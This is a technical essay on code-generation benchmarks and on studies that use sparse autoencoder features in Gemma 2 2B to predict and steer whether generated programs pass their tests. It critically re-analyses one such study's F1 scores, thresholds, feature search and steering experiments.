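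Easy benchmarks and small models suit feature studies. Researchers need access to the model's activations and a trained SAE, which limits them mostly to small open models such as Gemma 2 2B. They also need plenty of both passing and failing programs. A model that solves 97% of HumanEval leaves five failures to study, while Llama 3.2 3B leaves about 87. Researchers still use the same benchmarks to test new kinds of small code model. *AnCoder* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses them to test a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right.

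A somewhat stronger model needs harder tasks. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 444 LiveCodeBench tasks and labelled its first attempt at each as a pass (178) or a failure (266). These benchmarks can't show whether features found on tasks this short also predict the failures of frontier models on day-long software projects.

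### Deriving pass@k

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p each time it tries, independently of its other attempts. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The true p is unknown, so Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each task, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that pass. They then calculate the probability that a random group of k programs from this batch contains at least one that passes. This estimate is less noisy than generating exactly k programs and checking whether any of them passes, which gives only a 0 or a 1 for each task.

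Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The batch contains C(n, k) groups of size k, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k programs fail, every group of k programs includes at least one that passes, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

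If 3 of 10 generated programs pass the tests, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five programs, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. To prove it, Chen and colleagues use the fact that c follows a binomial distribution. The expected share of all-failing groups is the sum over i, from 0 to n − k, of

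[C(n − i, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The three counting terms simplify to C(n − k, i). Taking (1 − p)ᵏ out of the sum leaves

(1 − p)ᵏ × Σ C(n − k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ⁱ

The remaining sum adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k attempts, so it equals 1, leaving (1 − p)ᵏ. More directly, all the programs in any given group of k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected fraction of groups in which every program fails is also (1 − p)ᵏ.

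Putting the observed pass rate straight into the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. It amounts to drawing programs with replacement, so the same failed program can count several times within a group. Here it gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, which is exactly right if the true p is 0.30, but only because this batch happened to contain exactly three passes. Over many batches of ten from such a model, the naive formula averages about 0.76, while the unbiased estimator averages 0.832.

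The two formulas agree for k = 1, since both reduce to c/n. Pass@1 is also the score closest to what a feature study needs, because such a study labels individual programs. Labeling tasks instead can give a much higher base rate of success. In the MBPP paper, Google's largest model was given three solved tasks as examples in its prompt. It solved 58.4% of the test tasks at least once in 80 attempts, but only 16.8% of its programs passed.

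### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding means generating at temperature 0, so each task gets one program and pass@1 is the share of tasks that pass. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses this method on HumanEval+. Sampling uses a temperature above 0, and lower temperatures favor probable tokens more strongly. Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 from one of their smaller models at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures produce more varied programs, which helps pass@100 because only one of the hundred attempts has to succeed.

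Greedy and sampled pass@1 measure different things and can give different scores for the same model. Liu and colleagues report both for HumanEval. Phind-CodeLlama scored 71.3% with greedy decoding and 71.6% with sampling, but WizardCoder-CodeLlama scored 73.2% and 61.6%, even though the sampled score was the best from four temperatures.

The number of samples per task also varies. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of the StarCoder model used 200 samples per task for open models and 20 for models behind an API. Jain and colleagues use 10 on LiveCodeBench, at a temperature of 0.2. The score from a single run depends partly on chance. Llama 3.2 3B solved 82 HumanEval tasks in a single run of McAndrews's experiment but averaged 76.6 over five.

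Greedy decoding should produce the same labels on every run. But it gives only one program per prompt, so any comparison of passing and failing programs also compares different tasks. Sampling several programs per prompt allows comparisons within a task. It also suits features read at the last prompt token. Such a feature has the same value for all of a task's samples, so the natural target is c/n, the share that pass. With one sample from a task whose true pass rate is 0.5, the label is equally likely to be pass or fail, and even a feature that tracked the pass rate perfectly would look wrong half the time.

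### Wrong programs that pass

Test suites with only three or eight tests often miss bugs. One MBPP task requires a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. None of its tests uses a string that contains the character more than twice, so programs that delete every occurrence also pass. All the solutions from Google's best model deleted every occurrence. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks to see how often wrong programs pass. The model solved 33 of the tasks under the original tests but only 29 under both sets, so about 12% of the apparent successes were wrong.

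HumanEval has the same problem. Under the EvalPlus tests, GPT-4's greedy score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and StarCoder's from 34.1% to 29.3%, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed now failed. If a feature correctly detected the subtle bugs in these programs, the original labels would count each detection as a false alarm. The enlarged tests can also change how models compare. WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT tied at 73.2% on HumanEval but scored 64.6% and 63.4%, respectively, on HumanEval+.

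Programs can also pass because the prompt contains the tests. The original MBPP format includes all three assertions that are later used to label the program. One task requires a function that checks for Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). The only Woodall number in the assertions was 383, and the model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues describe such cases as very occasional, and the model solved only three more tasks when the prompt showed three assertions instead of one.

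Newer models seem to get much more out of visible tests. In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) gave five models the 148 hardest BigCodeBench tasks. Pass@1 was between 15.5% and 24.4% without the tests and between 37.2% and 54.7% with all of them in the prompt, including runs in which the prompt forbade their use. Some of this gain is legitimate, because a test can fill in a detail that a short description leaves out, such as the exact type of the output. But the pass/fail label then partly measures how well the model reads tests. This applies to Tahimic and Cheng's MBPP experiment on Gemma 2, whose prompt contained the three test cases.

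HumanEval's tests are only partly hidden. In task 136, the test input that crashes Codex's program is a list that also appears as an example in the docstring.

Contamination, a third way to pass without solving the task, happens when the tasks or their solutions were in the training data. LiveCodeBench's problem release dates can be used to detect it. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from that September, when the DeepSeek models came out. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable over the same period, so the later problems were probably not just harder overall. HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021 and have no such dates. A small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but only 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, which Jain and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting to HumanEval.

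In a feature study, contamination could make a feature for familiar text look like a feature for correct code, since the model passes more often on tasks it has memorized. LiveCodeBench protects against this only if researchers limit the tasks to those released after the model's training cutoff. Di Cicco selected tasks from all three difficulty levels but doesn't mention a date restriction.

### Correct programs that fail

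Austin and colleagues found flaws in some MBPP tasks, including descriptions with missing details, functions with odd arguments and tests that required two decimal numbers to match exactly. On 100 tasks that appear in both the original and edited versions, their largest model solved 63 in the original form and 79 after editing. Some of that difference is random variation, but a researcher who uses the original version will still label a good number of reasonable programs as failures.

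Time limits add more errors. A correct but slow program fails, and a borderline one can fail on a busy machine and pass on an idle one. Three of the 18 defective reference solutions in HumanEval were too slow on inputs of reasonable size. A limit on output length has a similar effect. Di Cicco capped each attempt at 1,024 tokens and does not report how many programs this cut off. If hard problems need longer programs, some failures are due to length, and a probe could predict them by detecting how long the answer will be.

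Extraction can break a program too. If the software cuts off the output too early, the function is incomplete, and if it keeps a sentence of explanation, Python reports a syntax error. Jain and colleagues gave base models a solved example in the prompt to avoid such formatting problems. McAndrews mentions two HumanEval tasks on which every model failed with a NameError, Python's error for an undefined name, and attributes this to the models inventing the same wrong identifier. That may be right, but three HumanEval prompts contain a helper function, and extraction software that dropped it would cause the same error.

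Even without extraction errors, a "fail" label covers different kinds of failure. In the MBPP paper, about 63% of the largest model's failures were failed assertions, and the rest were crashes or invalid code. In McAndrews's HumanEval tests, showing the model the error message fixed 50 to 67% of NameErrors, but only 4 to 24% of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer. A feature that predicts "fail" might therefore track broken syntax rather than faulty reasoning. Researchers can check this by saving the error type with each label, or they can put one known bug into a correct program so that the cause of the failure is known.

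### The InCoder discrepancy

InCoder's developers published a pass@1 of 19.4% for the model on the Python version of MBPP. Cassano and colleagues later measured 15.5%, and they list two differences in method. The developers prompted the model with only the description, whereas Cassano and colleagues added the function's first line and hid the assertions. The developers also generated one program per task, while Cassano and colleagues generated 200 and used the unbiased estimator.

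They suspect that the single sample inflated the published score, but for k = 1 the estimator is as unbiased with one sample as with 200, only noisier. Their reason is that one sample gives each task either 0% or 100%, while 200 similar programs rarely all pass. Those programs rarely all fail either, so the two effects cancel out on average. With a few hundred tasks, the one-sample estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a gap of 3.9 points is at the edge of what chance would produce.

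The prompt seems the more likely cause. A description alone doesn't include the function name the tests call, so the developers must have supplied it, perhaps by leaving the assertions in. Cassano and colleagues changed the Python prompts very little for HumanEval, and on that benchmark they reproduced InCoder's published score exactly.

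## Predicting failed code from single features in Gemma 2

In October 2025, Tahimic and Cheng asked whether any single feature in Gemma 2 2B predicts, before the model writes a program, whether the program will pass its tests. They concluded that one feature reliably predicts failure, and they suggested using it as an alarm for generated code that developers should review. Their evidence is an F1 of 0.821, slightly lower than the F1 from flagging every program.

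### A method borrowed from factual questions

The design comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether language models recognize the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. It found features that activate almost exclusively on names the model has learned facts about, and others that activate on names it hasn't. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong answer. The best predictor, in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.732 on held-out questions. It activates on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

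Tahimic and Cheng replaced the factual questions with MBPP tasks. For each task, the base version of Gemma 2 2B wrote one program at temperature 0. A program counted as correct if it passed all three tests, and the pass rate was 29.9%. They read the Gemma Scope features at the last prompt token in all 26 layers.

Like Ferrando and colleagues, they used half of the tasks to choose features, 10% to set thresholds and 40% for the final measurements. They also copied the 2% filter on features common in ordinary text.

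### Two ways to rank features

To find features that predict the outcome, Tahimic and Cheng ranked them by a t-statistic:

t = (m_fail − m_pass) / √(s_fail² / N_fail + s_pass² / N_pass)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activation on failing or passing tasks, and N is the number of tasks in each group. A high t means the feature activates more strongly on failing tasks, by more than its ordinary variation would explain. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for predicting success.

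The interventions used features chosen by a separation score, f_fail − f_pass, where f_fail and f_pass are the shares of failing and passing tasks on which the feature is active at all. A feature that is active on every task, but more strongly on the failing ones, can have a high t-statistic but a separation score of zero.

They took the highest-scoring feature for each purpose. Gemma Scope numbers layers from 0, so layer 25 is the last.

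| Purpose | Layer | Feature number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict success | 16 | 14439 | t = 5.086 |
| Predict failure | 19 | 5441 | t = 5.680 |
| Steer toward success | 16 | 11225 | separation = 0.221 |
| Steer toward failure | 25 | 2853 | separation = 0.201 |

Tahimic and Cheng describe features with a high separation score as switch-like, meaning that they fire mostly for one kind of code. The scores they found are too low to fit that description. A separation of 0.221 could come from a feature that is active on 60% of passing tasks and 38% of failing ones.

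### Comparing the predictors with a constant answer

On the held-out tasks, both predictors had an AUROC of about 0.6, but the failure feature had an F1 of 0.821 and the success feature 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng inferred from the gap in F1 that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code.

However, the two F1 scores have different baselines because 70% of the programs fail and 30% pass. Flach and Kull show in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* that the baseline to beat for F1 is a classifier that always predicts the positive class. If the positive class has base rate b, this classifier's F1 is 2b / (1 + b). For failure, b is 0.701 and the F1 is 0.824.

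This calculation assumes that the reported pass rate of 29.9% also holds for the held-out tasks. Tahimic and Cheng give rates instead of counts, but the counts can be worked out. A total of 388 held-out tasks, with 116 passing and 272 failing, reproduces to the last digit every precision and recall they report and the percentages in their intervention experiments.

| Predictor | Tasks flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
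|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure feature | 381 | 268 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Always "fails" | 388 | 272 | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Success feature | 265 | 96 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Always "passes" | 388 | 116 | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

The failure predictor flags all but seven tasks, and the generated code fails on four of those seven. A developer who checked every flagged program would review 98% of the generated programs.

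The success feature does better than its baseline. Flach and Kull propose a rescaled F1, (F1 − b) / ((1 − b) × F1), where b is the base rate. On this scale, always predicting the positive class scores 0.5 at any base rate, the failure feature scores 0.49, and the success feature scores 0.58. If either feature is the better predictor, it is the success feature, contrary to what Tahimic and Cheng describe.

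The threshold explains why two features with about the same AUROC behave so differently. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the highest possible F1 comes from flagging every example whose probability of carrying the label is at least half of that F1. For failure, the F1 is 0.82, so the cutoff is 41%. A weak feature will rarely lower a task's probability of failure from 70% to below 41%, so flagging nearly everything maximizes F1. For success, the cutoff is about 25%, close to the base rate of 30%, so even a weak feature can push many tasks below it. Tahimic and Cheng don't state how they chose their thresholds, but the results look like what maximizing F1 would produce.

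### What the two features respond to

The counts also cast doubt on the idea that the failure feature detects anomalies, because the feature is active on 98% of MBPP prompts. The threshold excludes only seven tasks, and SAE activations are never negative, so the feature must be active on the other 381, including 113 that the model solved.

Every prompt has the same format and ends with the same line, `# Solution:`, where Tahimic and Cheng measured the feature. Since the feature passed the filter for ordinary text, it may simply respond to this kind of prompt, with a strength that varies a little from task to task. Looking at other texts that activate the feature would test this.

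The failure feature promotes the spellings of `None` that led to the anomaly interpretation, but also `SourceChecksum`, a Polish word for "authoritative" and an Arabic word. The success feature's top tokens include "edea", "4141", an end-of-text marker and several strings of repeated Arabic letters. Tahimic and Cheng say that this feature responds to formatting and therefore misclassifies tidy but incorrect code as correct. However, few of its listed tokens look like formatting, and at the last prompt token the model has not yet written any code.

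### Why F1 rises with temperature

Tahimic and Cheng repeated the test with programs sampled at temperatures up to 1.4. The failure feature's F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986, while the success feature did worse. They say the failure feature improved because anomalies remain detectable however random the sampling is, and the success feature got worse because it depends on formatting.

A change in the base rate would explain both. The feature activations are read at the last prompt token, before sampling begins, so temperature can't change them and only affects which programs pass.

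Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, studies how precision and F-scores depend on the ratio of positive to negative examples when a classifier itself stays the same. For the failure alarm,

precision = 0.985b / (0.985b + 0.974(1 − b))

where b is now the share of programs that fail, 0.985 is the share of failing tasks that the alarm flags and 0.974 is the share of passing tasks that it flags. The table keeps these two rates fixed, along with the corresponding rates for the success feature, and changes only b.

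| Programs that fail | F1, failure feature | F1, always "fails" | F1, success feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.504 |
| 80% | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.384 |
| 90% | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.223 |
| 98.7% | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.034 |

The last row matches the reported 0.986 even though the feature is no better, and the success feature's F1 drops sharply. In a real experiment, the two flagging rates would shift somewhat as different tasks fail, but for the failure alarm both are so close to 1 that the shift can hardly matter.

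Tahimic and Cheng don't report the pass rate at each temperature, so the 98.7% is an inference. But an F1 of 0.986 requires a precision of at least 0.972, meaning that at least 97% of the programs the alarm flags fail. If it still flags nearly every task, then nearly all the programs fail.

Other measurements make a steep drop in the pass rate plausible, though they don't establish its size. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) tested four other models on programming, mathematics and reasoning tasks, typically with 1,500 samples per task at each temperature. When a model solved a task at temperature 0, its success rate usually fell steadily toward zero as the temperature rose. On the remaining tasks, the success rate usually rose to a single peak and then fell.

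*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates for Gemma 2 2B on a TypeScript version of MBPP of 50.4% at a temperature of 0.1, 49.1% at 0.5 and 43.3% at 1.0. The language and prompt differ from Tahimic and Cheng's, so the absolute pass rates aren't comparable. The modest decline up to 1.0 suggests that most of the collapse happened between 1.0 and 1.4.

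### The same feature in the instruction-tuned model

Tahimic and Cheng also applied the same failure feature, without training a new SAE, to a version of Gemma 2 2B that Google had trained further to follow instructions. This model passed 38.4% of the tasks, and the feature's F1 was 0.772. They took the F1 scores above 0.75 in both models as evidence that instruction tuning preserves the mechanism for detecting errors.

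With a failure rate of 61.6%, predicting failure every time gives an F1 of 0.762. The feature's F1 is 0.010 higher. A classifier that flagged every program except 8 of the 149 that passed would match it. Predicting failure every time also reaches the 0.75 mark whenever at least 60% of programs fail, as they do in both models.

F1 fell from 0.821 to 0.772 as the base rate fell, so neither the drop nor the fact that F1 stayed above 0.75 shows how well the feature held up in the tuned model. Compared with the constant answer, the feature did slightly better in the tuned model, but the difference is too small to mean much on 388 tasks.

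### The best of 426,000 features

Another problem is that the best of so many candidate features can score well by chance. The smallest SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained have 16,384 features per layer, which gave Tahimic and Cheng 425,984 to choose from before filtering.

If all the features were unrelated to the outcome, independent of each other, and had t-statistics that followed a standard normal curve, the largest of the 425,984 values would average about 4.7. The maximum would reach 5.1, the success feature's score, by chance in roughly one search out of 13, and 5.7, the failure feature's score, in about one out of 350. These estimates are rough, because many features overlap and the filter removed some, which makes high scores by chance less likely, while real activations are often skewed, which makes such scores more likely.

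*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes this criticism of correlating thousands of features with task labels, and proposes a method for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are spurious. Ferrando and colleagues partly guarded against spurious features by scoring each feature separately on different types of entity and ranking it by its lowest score. A feature that scored well on films by chance would usually score poorly on songs and so rank low. Tahimic and Cheng did not group their MBPP tasks, although they could have done so by type of problem.

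The paper also defines the t-statistic inconsistently. It says that the means and standard deviations come only from non-zero activations, but that N counts all the tasks. This exaggerates the evidence for features that rarely fire. The half of MBPP used for selection has about 146 passing and 341 failing tasks, if its pass rate is also 30%. Suppose a feature is active on 6 of the passing tasks, with a mean of 4, and on 10 of the failing tasks, with a mean of 6, and both standard deviations are 2. Then t is an unremarkable 1.9 if the sample sizes are the 6 and 10 activations actually measured, but 10.1 if they are 146 and 341.

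That is well above the published scores. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some rare feature would probably reach such a value, so the code may have included the zeros or excluded rare features in a step the paper doesn't describe. Ferrando and colleagues give the same formula without mentioning a restriction to non-zero activations. Including the zeros makes little difference for the chosen failure feature, which is active on nearly every task, but it does affect which other features could have been selected.

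Rare features also cause problems in other searches. In an experiment on small Pythia models, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first selected the twelve features that seemed most selective, but their top tokens occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to test an intervention.

### The signal on held-out tasks

Tahimic and Cheng set aside 40% of the tasks for the final measurements and didn't use them to choose the features, which protects the AUROC from this problem. With 116 passing and 272 failing tasks, a feature unrelated to the outcome would have an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.03. An AUROC of 0.6 is about three standard errors above chance, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

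Some of the difference seen during selection was probably luck. If activations are normally distributed with equal variance, a t-statistic of 5.7 on the selection tasks corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. A fall to about 0.6 on new tasks is expected after picking the highest score from a large set.

An AUROC of 0.6 is still weak. Of the 123 held-out tasks below the success feature's threshold, 103 (84%) failed, compared with 64% of the 265 above it. Reviewing the 123 programs below the threshold would find 103 incorrect ones, compared with about 86 in a random sample of the same size, but would miss the 169 incorrect programs above it.

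The signal may represent the difficulty of the task or something correlated with it, such as the type of problem or the length of the prompt. Unlike Di Cicco, Tahimic and Cheng report no check on prompt length.

The labels may also hide part of the signal. Orly and colleagues found a common group of fairly easy tasks that a model fails at temperature 0 but often solves with slightly random sampling. A feature that correctly marked such a task as easy would count as wrong under greedy decoding.

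The search considered only one feature at a time, so Gemma's activations may contain more information about the outcome than these two features capture. Classifiers that use the whole activation have done much better on other models. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* reports AUROCs above 0.85 for such classifiers on LiveCodeBench.

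## Adding and removing correctness features in Gemma 2

A feature that predicts failure poorly could still be good for changing the outcome, since the direction that best detects a concept may differ from the one that best controls it. Tahimic and Cheng tested this with two other features, chosen by separation score. The "correct" feature, at layer 16, is active more often on tasks that Gemma 2 2B solves, and the "incorrect" feature, at layer 25, is active more often on tasks it fails. The researchers added each feature's direction while the model wrote programs. In a separate experiment, they edited the model's weights so that it could no longer use the direction.

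### Steering and direction removal

Steering adds a multiple of a feature direction d to the residual activation x:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error doesn't damage the output.

Even so, steering rarely changes only one feature. In the earlier worked example, the activation was (3, 1) and only the first of three features was active. Adding the third feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), with a strength of 2 gives (4.2, 2.6). The third feature's score rises from 2.6 to 4.6, as intended, but the second's also rises, from 1 to 2.6, above its threshold of 1.5. All three features are now active because their directions overlap.

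Direction removal, also called weight orthogonalization, changes the model permanently. It edits every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W_new = W − W dᵀd

Here d is a row vector of length 1. Each row w of the matrix becomes w − (w·d)d, which is perpendicular to d. For a row (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), w·d is 2.6, and the new row is (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). Its dot product with d is zero, so it can't write along that direction. Its component along the first feature's direction, (1, 0), also falls from 3 to 1.44, again because the two directions overlap.

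If steering changes the programs, the model responds to more of the direction but may not rely on it in normal use. Removal tests that reliance, and a change in the programs means that the model does normally use the direction, though perhaps for something much more basic than correctness. Removal is also the broader edit because it affects every layer and every token, even for a feature that researchers found at one layer and one token.

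Both edits disturb the model, so both need a control feature. Ferrando and colleagues, whose method Tahimic and Cheng adapted, steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength as the feature being tested, and reported the mean and spread. Tahimic and Cheng used a single control, feature 4801 at layer 1, which did not distinguish passing from failing tasks. They gave it the same α as the feature being tested, but a steering vector of a given size can be much larger or smaller relative to the activation at layer 1 than at layer 16 or 25.

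### Choosing the strength

To find α, Tahimic and Cheng first tried values at intervals of 10, then narrowed the best range with a golden-section search, which repeatedly compares two points inside an interval and discards the worse end. For the correct feature, they maximized the share of failing programs that steering fixed, which gave α = 29.

That objective does not count the programs that steering breaks, so the search did not favor weaker steering that would break fewer of them. The value of 29 is also imprecise because the calibration set was small. It was 10% of MBPP, or about 97 tasks, of which about 68 would fail. If steering fixed 4% of those, as it did in the final test, the search was choosing between strengths that fixed two, three or four programs.

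The steering strength for the incorrect feature, α, was chosen to maximize the average of two numbers: the share of passing programs that steering broke, and the similarity between the old and new code. The aim was to break programs but keep their structure. However, a strength of zero breaks nothing and leaves the code identical, which scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Breaking every program by replacing all its code also scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, and slightly more if any original tokens remain. The search selected α = 287.

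At that strength, a correct function for the volume of a sphere turned into a string of repeated 8s. The tokens that this feature promotes are mostly variants of "eight", and layer 25 is the last layer, so the model does almost no further processing of the added direction before it affects the output. The control feature also ruined the code at 287. Tahimic and Cheng acknowledge that they failed to find a useful "incorrect" feature.

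For scale, Ferrando and colleagues used steering strengths of 400 to 550, which they put at about twice the length of the residual activation in the layers they steered. That implies a length of 200 to 275. The length varies by layer, but by this rough estimate a strength of 29 is modest and a strength of 287 is about as large as the activation.

### Programs fixed and programs broken

Steering with the correct feature fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the passing ones. One of the repaired programs was supposed to count how often each character occurs in a string. The original version returned a dictionary in which every count was zero. The steered version corrected the algorithm by looping over the string and counting each character.

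The two percentages have different denominators, 272 failing programs and 116 passing ones, so they correspond to 11 programs fixed and 17 broken. Across all 388 tasks, steering gains 2.8 percentage points and loses 4.4, which lowers the pass rate from 29.9% to 28.4%. At these rates, steering would raise the pass rate only if fewer than about 22% of programs passed without it.

A net loss of six programs could be chance. If each changed program were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 17 would occur about a third of the time. So the experiment doesn't show that steering makes the model worse, but it gives no sign of improvement.

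Tahimic and Cheng call the 4.04% statistically significant (p < 0.001). They describe one-tailed binomial tests against the unsteered model and against the control feature. The first test is almost meaningless because the unsteered model's correction rate is zero by definition, so a single repaired program would reject the null hypothesis. The second is the right kind of test, but it depends on one control feature from a different layer.

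The removal experiment provides another comparison. Removal has no strength setting, so the model without the control direction should be the same in both reported removal tests. It fixed 5.5% of failing programs in one test and broke 19.0% of passing programs in the other.

| Edit | Fixed, of 272 failing | Broken, of 116 passing | Passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 116 |
| Add the correct feature's direction (α = 29) | 11 | 17 | 110 |
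| Remove the control feature's direction | 15 | 22 | 109 |

Removing a direction chosen for being uninformative fixed more programs than steering toward correctness did, with nearly the same ratio of fixed to broken programs. The two edits differ in kind, so this isn't a matched control, but it shows that a disturbance unrelated to correctness can repair 4 or 5% of failures. A small change to the activations may act like the slight randomness that, as Orly and colleagues found, lets a model solve some tasks it fails at temperature 0.

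The instruction-tuned model adds little evidence. Steering with the same feature and α fixed 7 of its 239 failing programs (2.93%). Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the correction mechanism survives instruction tuning, but they don't report how many of the 149 passing programs steering broke. Breaking seven would cancel the gain, and at the base model's rate steering would break about 22.

Ferrando and colleagues had much stronger evidence for the same kind of transfer. They took a feature for unrecognized names from the base version of Gemma 2 2B and added its direction in the chat version. The chat version then declined to answer nearly all of the 100 questions about each type of entity.

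A larger experiment on multiple-choice questions also found that features can predict errors without being useful for correcting them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov et al., 2026) studied two Gemma 3 models on eight datasets. Classifiers that read up to 1,000 SAE features at the last prompt token predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. The researchers then screened out features that tracked the prompt format, the answer letters or the topic, and changed the rest one at a time.

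Editing the chosen features over the question or the answer options corrected 0.189% of the initially wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. The chosen features had more influence than random ones, but they corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong. At the last prompt token, where Tahimic and Cheng read their features, random features did slightly better, correcting 18 answers in 9,950 trials, compared with 2 in 2,500 for the chosen features.

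### Steering only when failure is predicted

Tahimic and Cheng propose to avoid the damage by combining their two results. They would steer the model only on tasks that the failure-predicting feature flags.

Gating with the paper's predictor would change almost nothing, because the predictor flags all but seven of the 388 tasks. The gate would protect only three correct programs. The table applies the measured rates of fixing and breaking programs to each group of tasks, which assumes the rates are the same inside and outside the group.

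| When to steer | Expected fixed | Expected broken | Passing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 116 |
| Always | 11 | 17 | 110 |
| When the failure feature predicts failure | 10.8 | 16.6 | 110.3 |
| When the success feature does not predict success | 4.2 | 2.9 | 117.2 |
| Only on programs that really fail | 11 | 0 | 127 |

Gating helps only if more than 78% of the flagged tasks are failures. For the failure feature, the figure is only 70%. The success feature would work better, because 84% of the tasks below its threshold fail. Even then, the expected gain is about one program in 388, and it could easily disappear if steering is least able to fix the tasks that look hardest.

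A perfect gate would raise the pass rate to 32.7%. In this experiment, a developer could get one without any feature by running the tests included in the prompt and steering only after a failure. But the developer could instead sample a second program after a failure, and Tahimic and Cheng don't compare steering with this simpler option.

Gating is a sound idea, and others have built better gates. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes steering a small Qwen3 model to report when a mathematics problem has no solution. Without a gate, the steered model also gave up on a large fraction of the problems it could solve. Steering only at tokens where a probe's output exceeded 0.5 greatly reduced this effect.

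Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, saw the same trade-off between fixing wrong answers and spoiling right ones. They steered about 50 MLP neurons instead of an SAE feature, and only when a classifier predicted from the prompt that the model would fail. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The method raised Qwen3 1.7B's score on MBPP from 68.8% to 72.2%, a net gain of 13 tasks if the score covers the usual 378.

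The two studies also selected neurons differently. Dong and colleagues compared correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem, so task difficulty could not explain the difference. Tahimic and Cheng had one program per task, so they could only compare programs from different tasks.

It is less clear how much the gate itself contributed. Dong and colleagues report results with and without it only for two AIME sets, where the gate raised accuracy from 56.5% to 60.9% and from 45.5% to 54.5%. Those percentages fit test sets of 23 and 22 problems, so the gate added one correct answer on the first set and two on the second.

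Steering can also raise a pass rate without a gate. In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) steered models writing Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They shifted the outputs of a set of attention heads, the separate units in a layer's attention part, toward the average output for correct designs. Pass@1 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model rose from 37.1% to 48.7%, after subtracting any programs that steering broke.

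Akyash and colleagues use a push proportional to the distance between the current activation and the average for correct designs. The push shrinks as the activation approaches that average, which gives some of the protection of a gate. Tahimic and Cheng add 29 units whether or not the model was already going to produce correct code. But Akyash and colleagues switched random heads off without also trying to steer them, so it's uncertain how much of the gain depends on having picked the right heads.

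### What removal breaks

Removing the correct feature's direction had a far larger effect than adding it. It broke 97 of the 116 passing programs (83.6%), compared with 22 for the control. The edited model wrote either task-relevant comments or nothing where it had previously written working functions. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model still represented the task, and that the direction is necessary for generating code.

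That conclusion is reasonable, but it concerns whether the model can generate code at all, while the paper's larger claim is about correctness. A model that can't start a function fails every test, even if it could otherwise solve the problem. If removal had damaged only a correctness mechanism, one would expect complete programs with more mistakes, such as wrong conditions or missing cases.

The spaces, tabs and comment marks that the feature promotes also suggest that it may just help the model choose between code, comments and blank space. Python functions need indentation, so a feature with this role would produce this result without carrying any information about whether the code is correct. The feature's higher frequency on solved tasks is consistent with this explanation if the model sometimes fails because it writes something other than a program.

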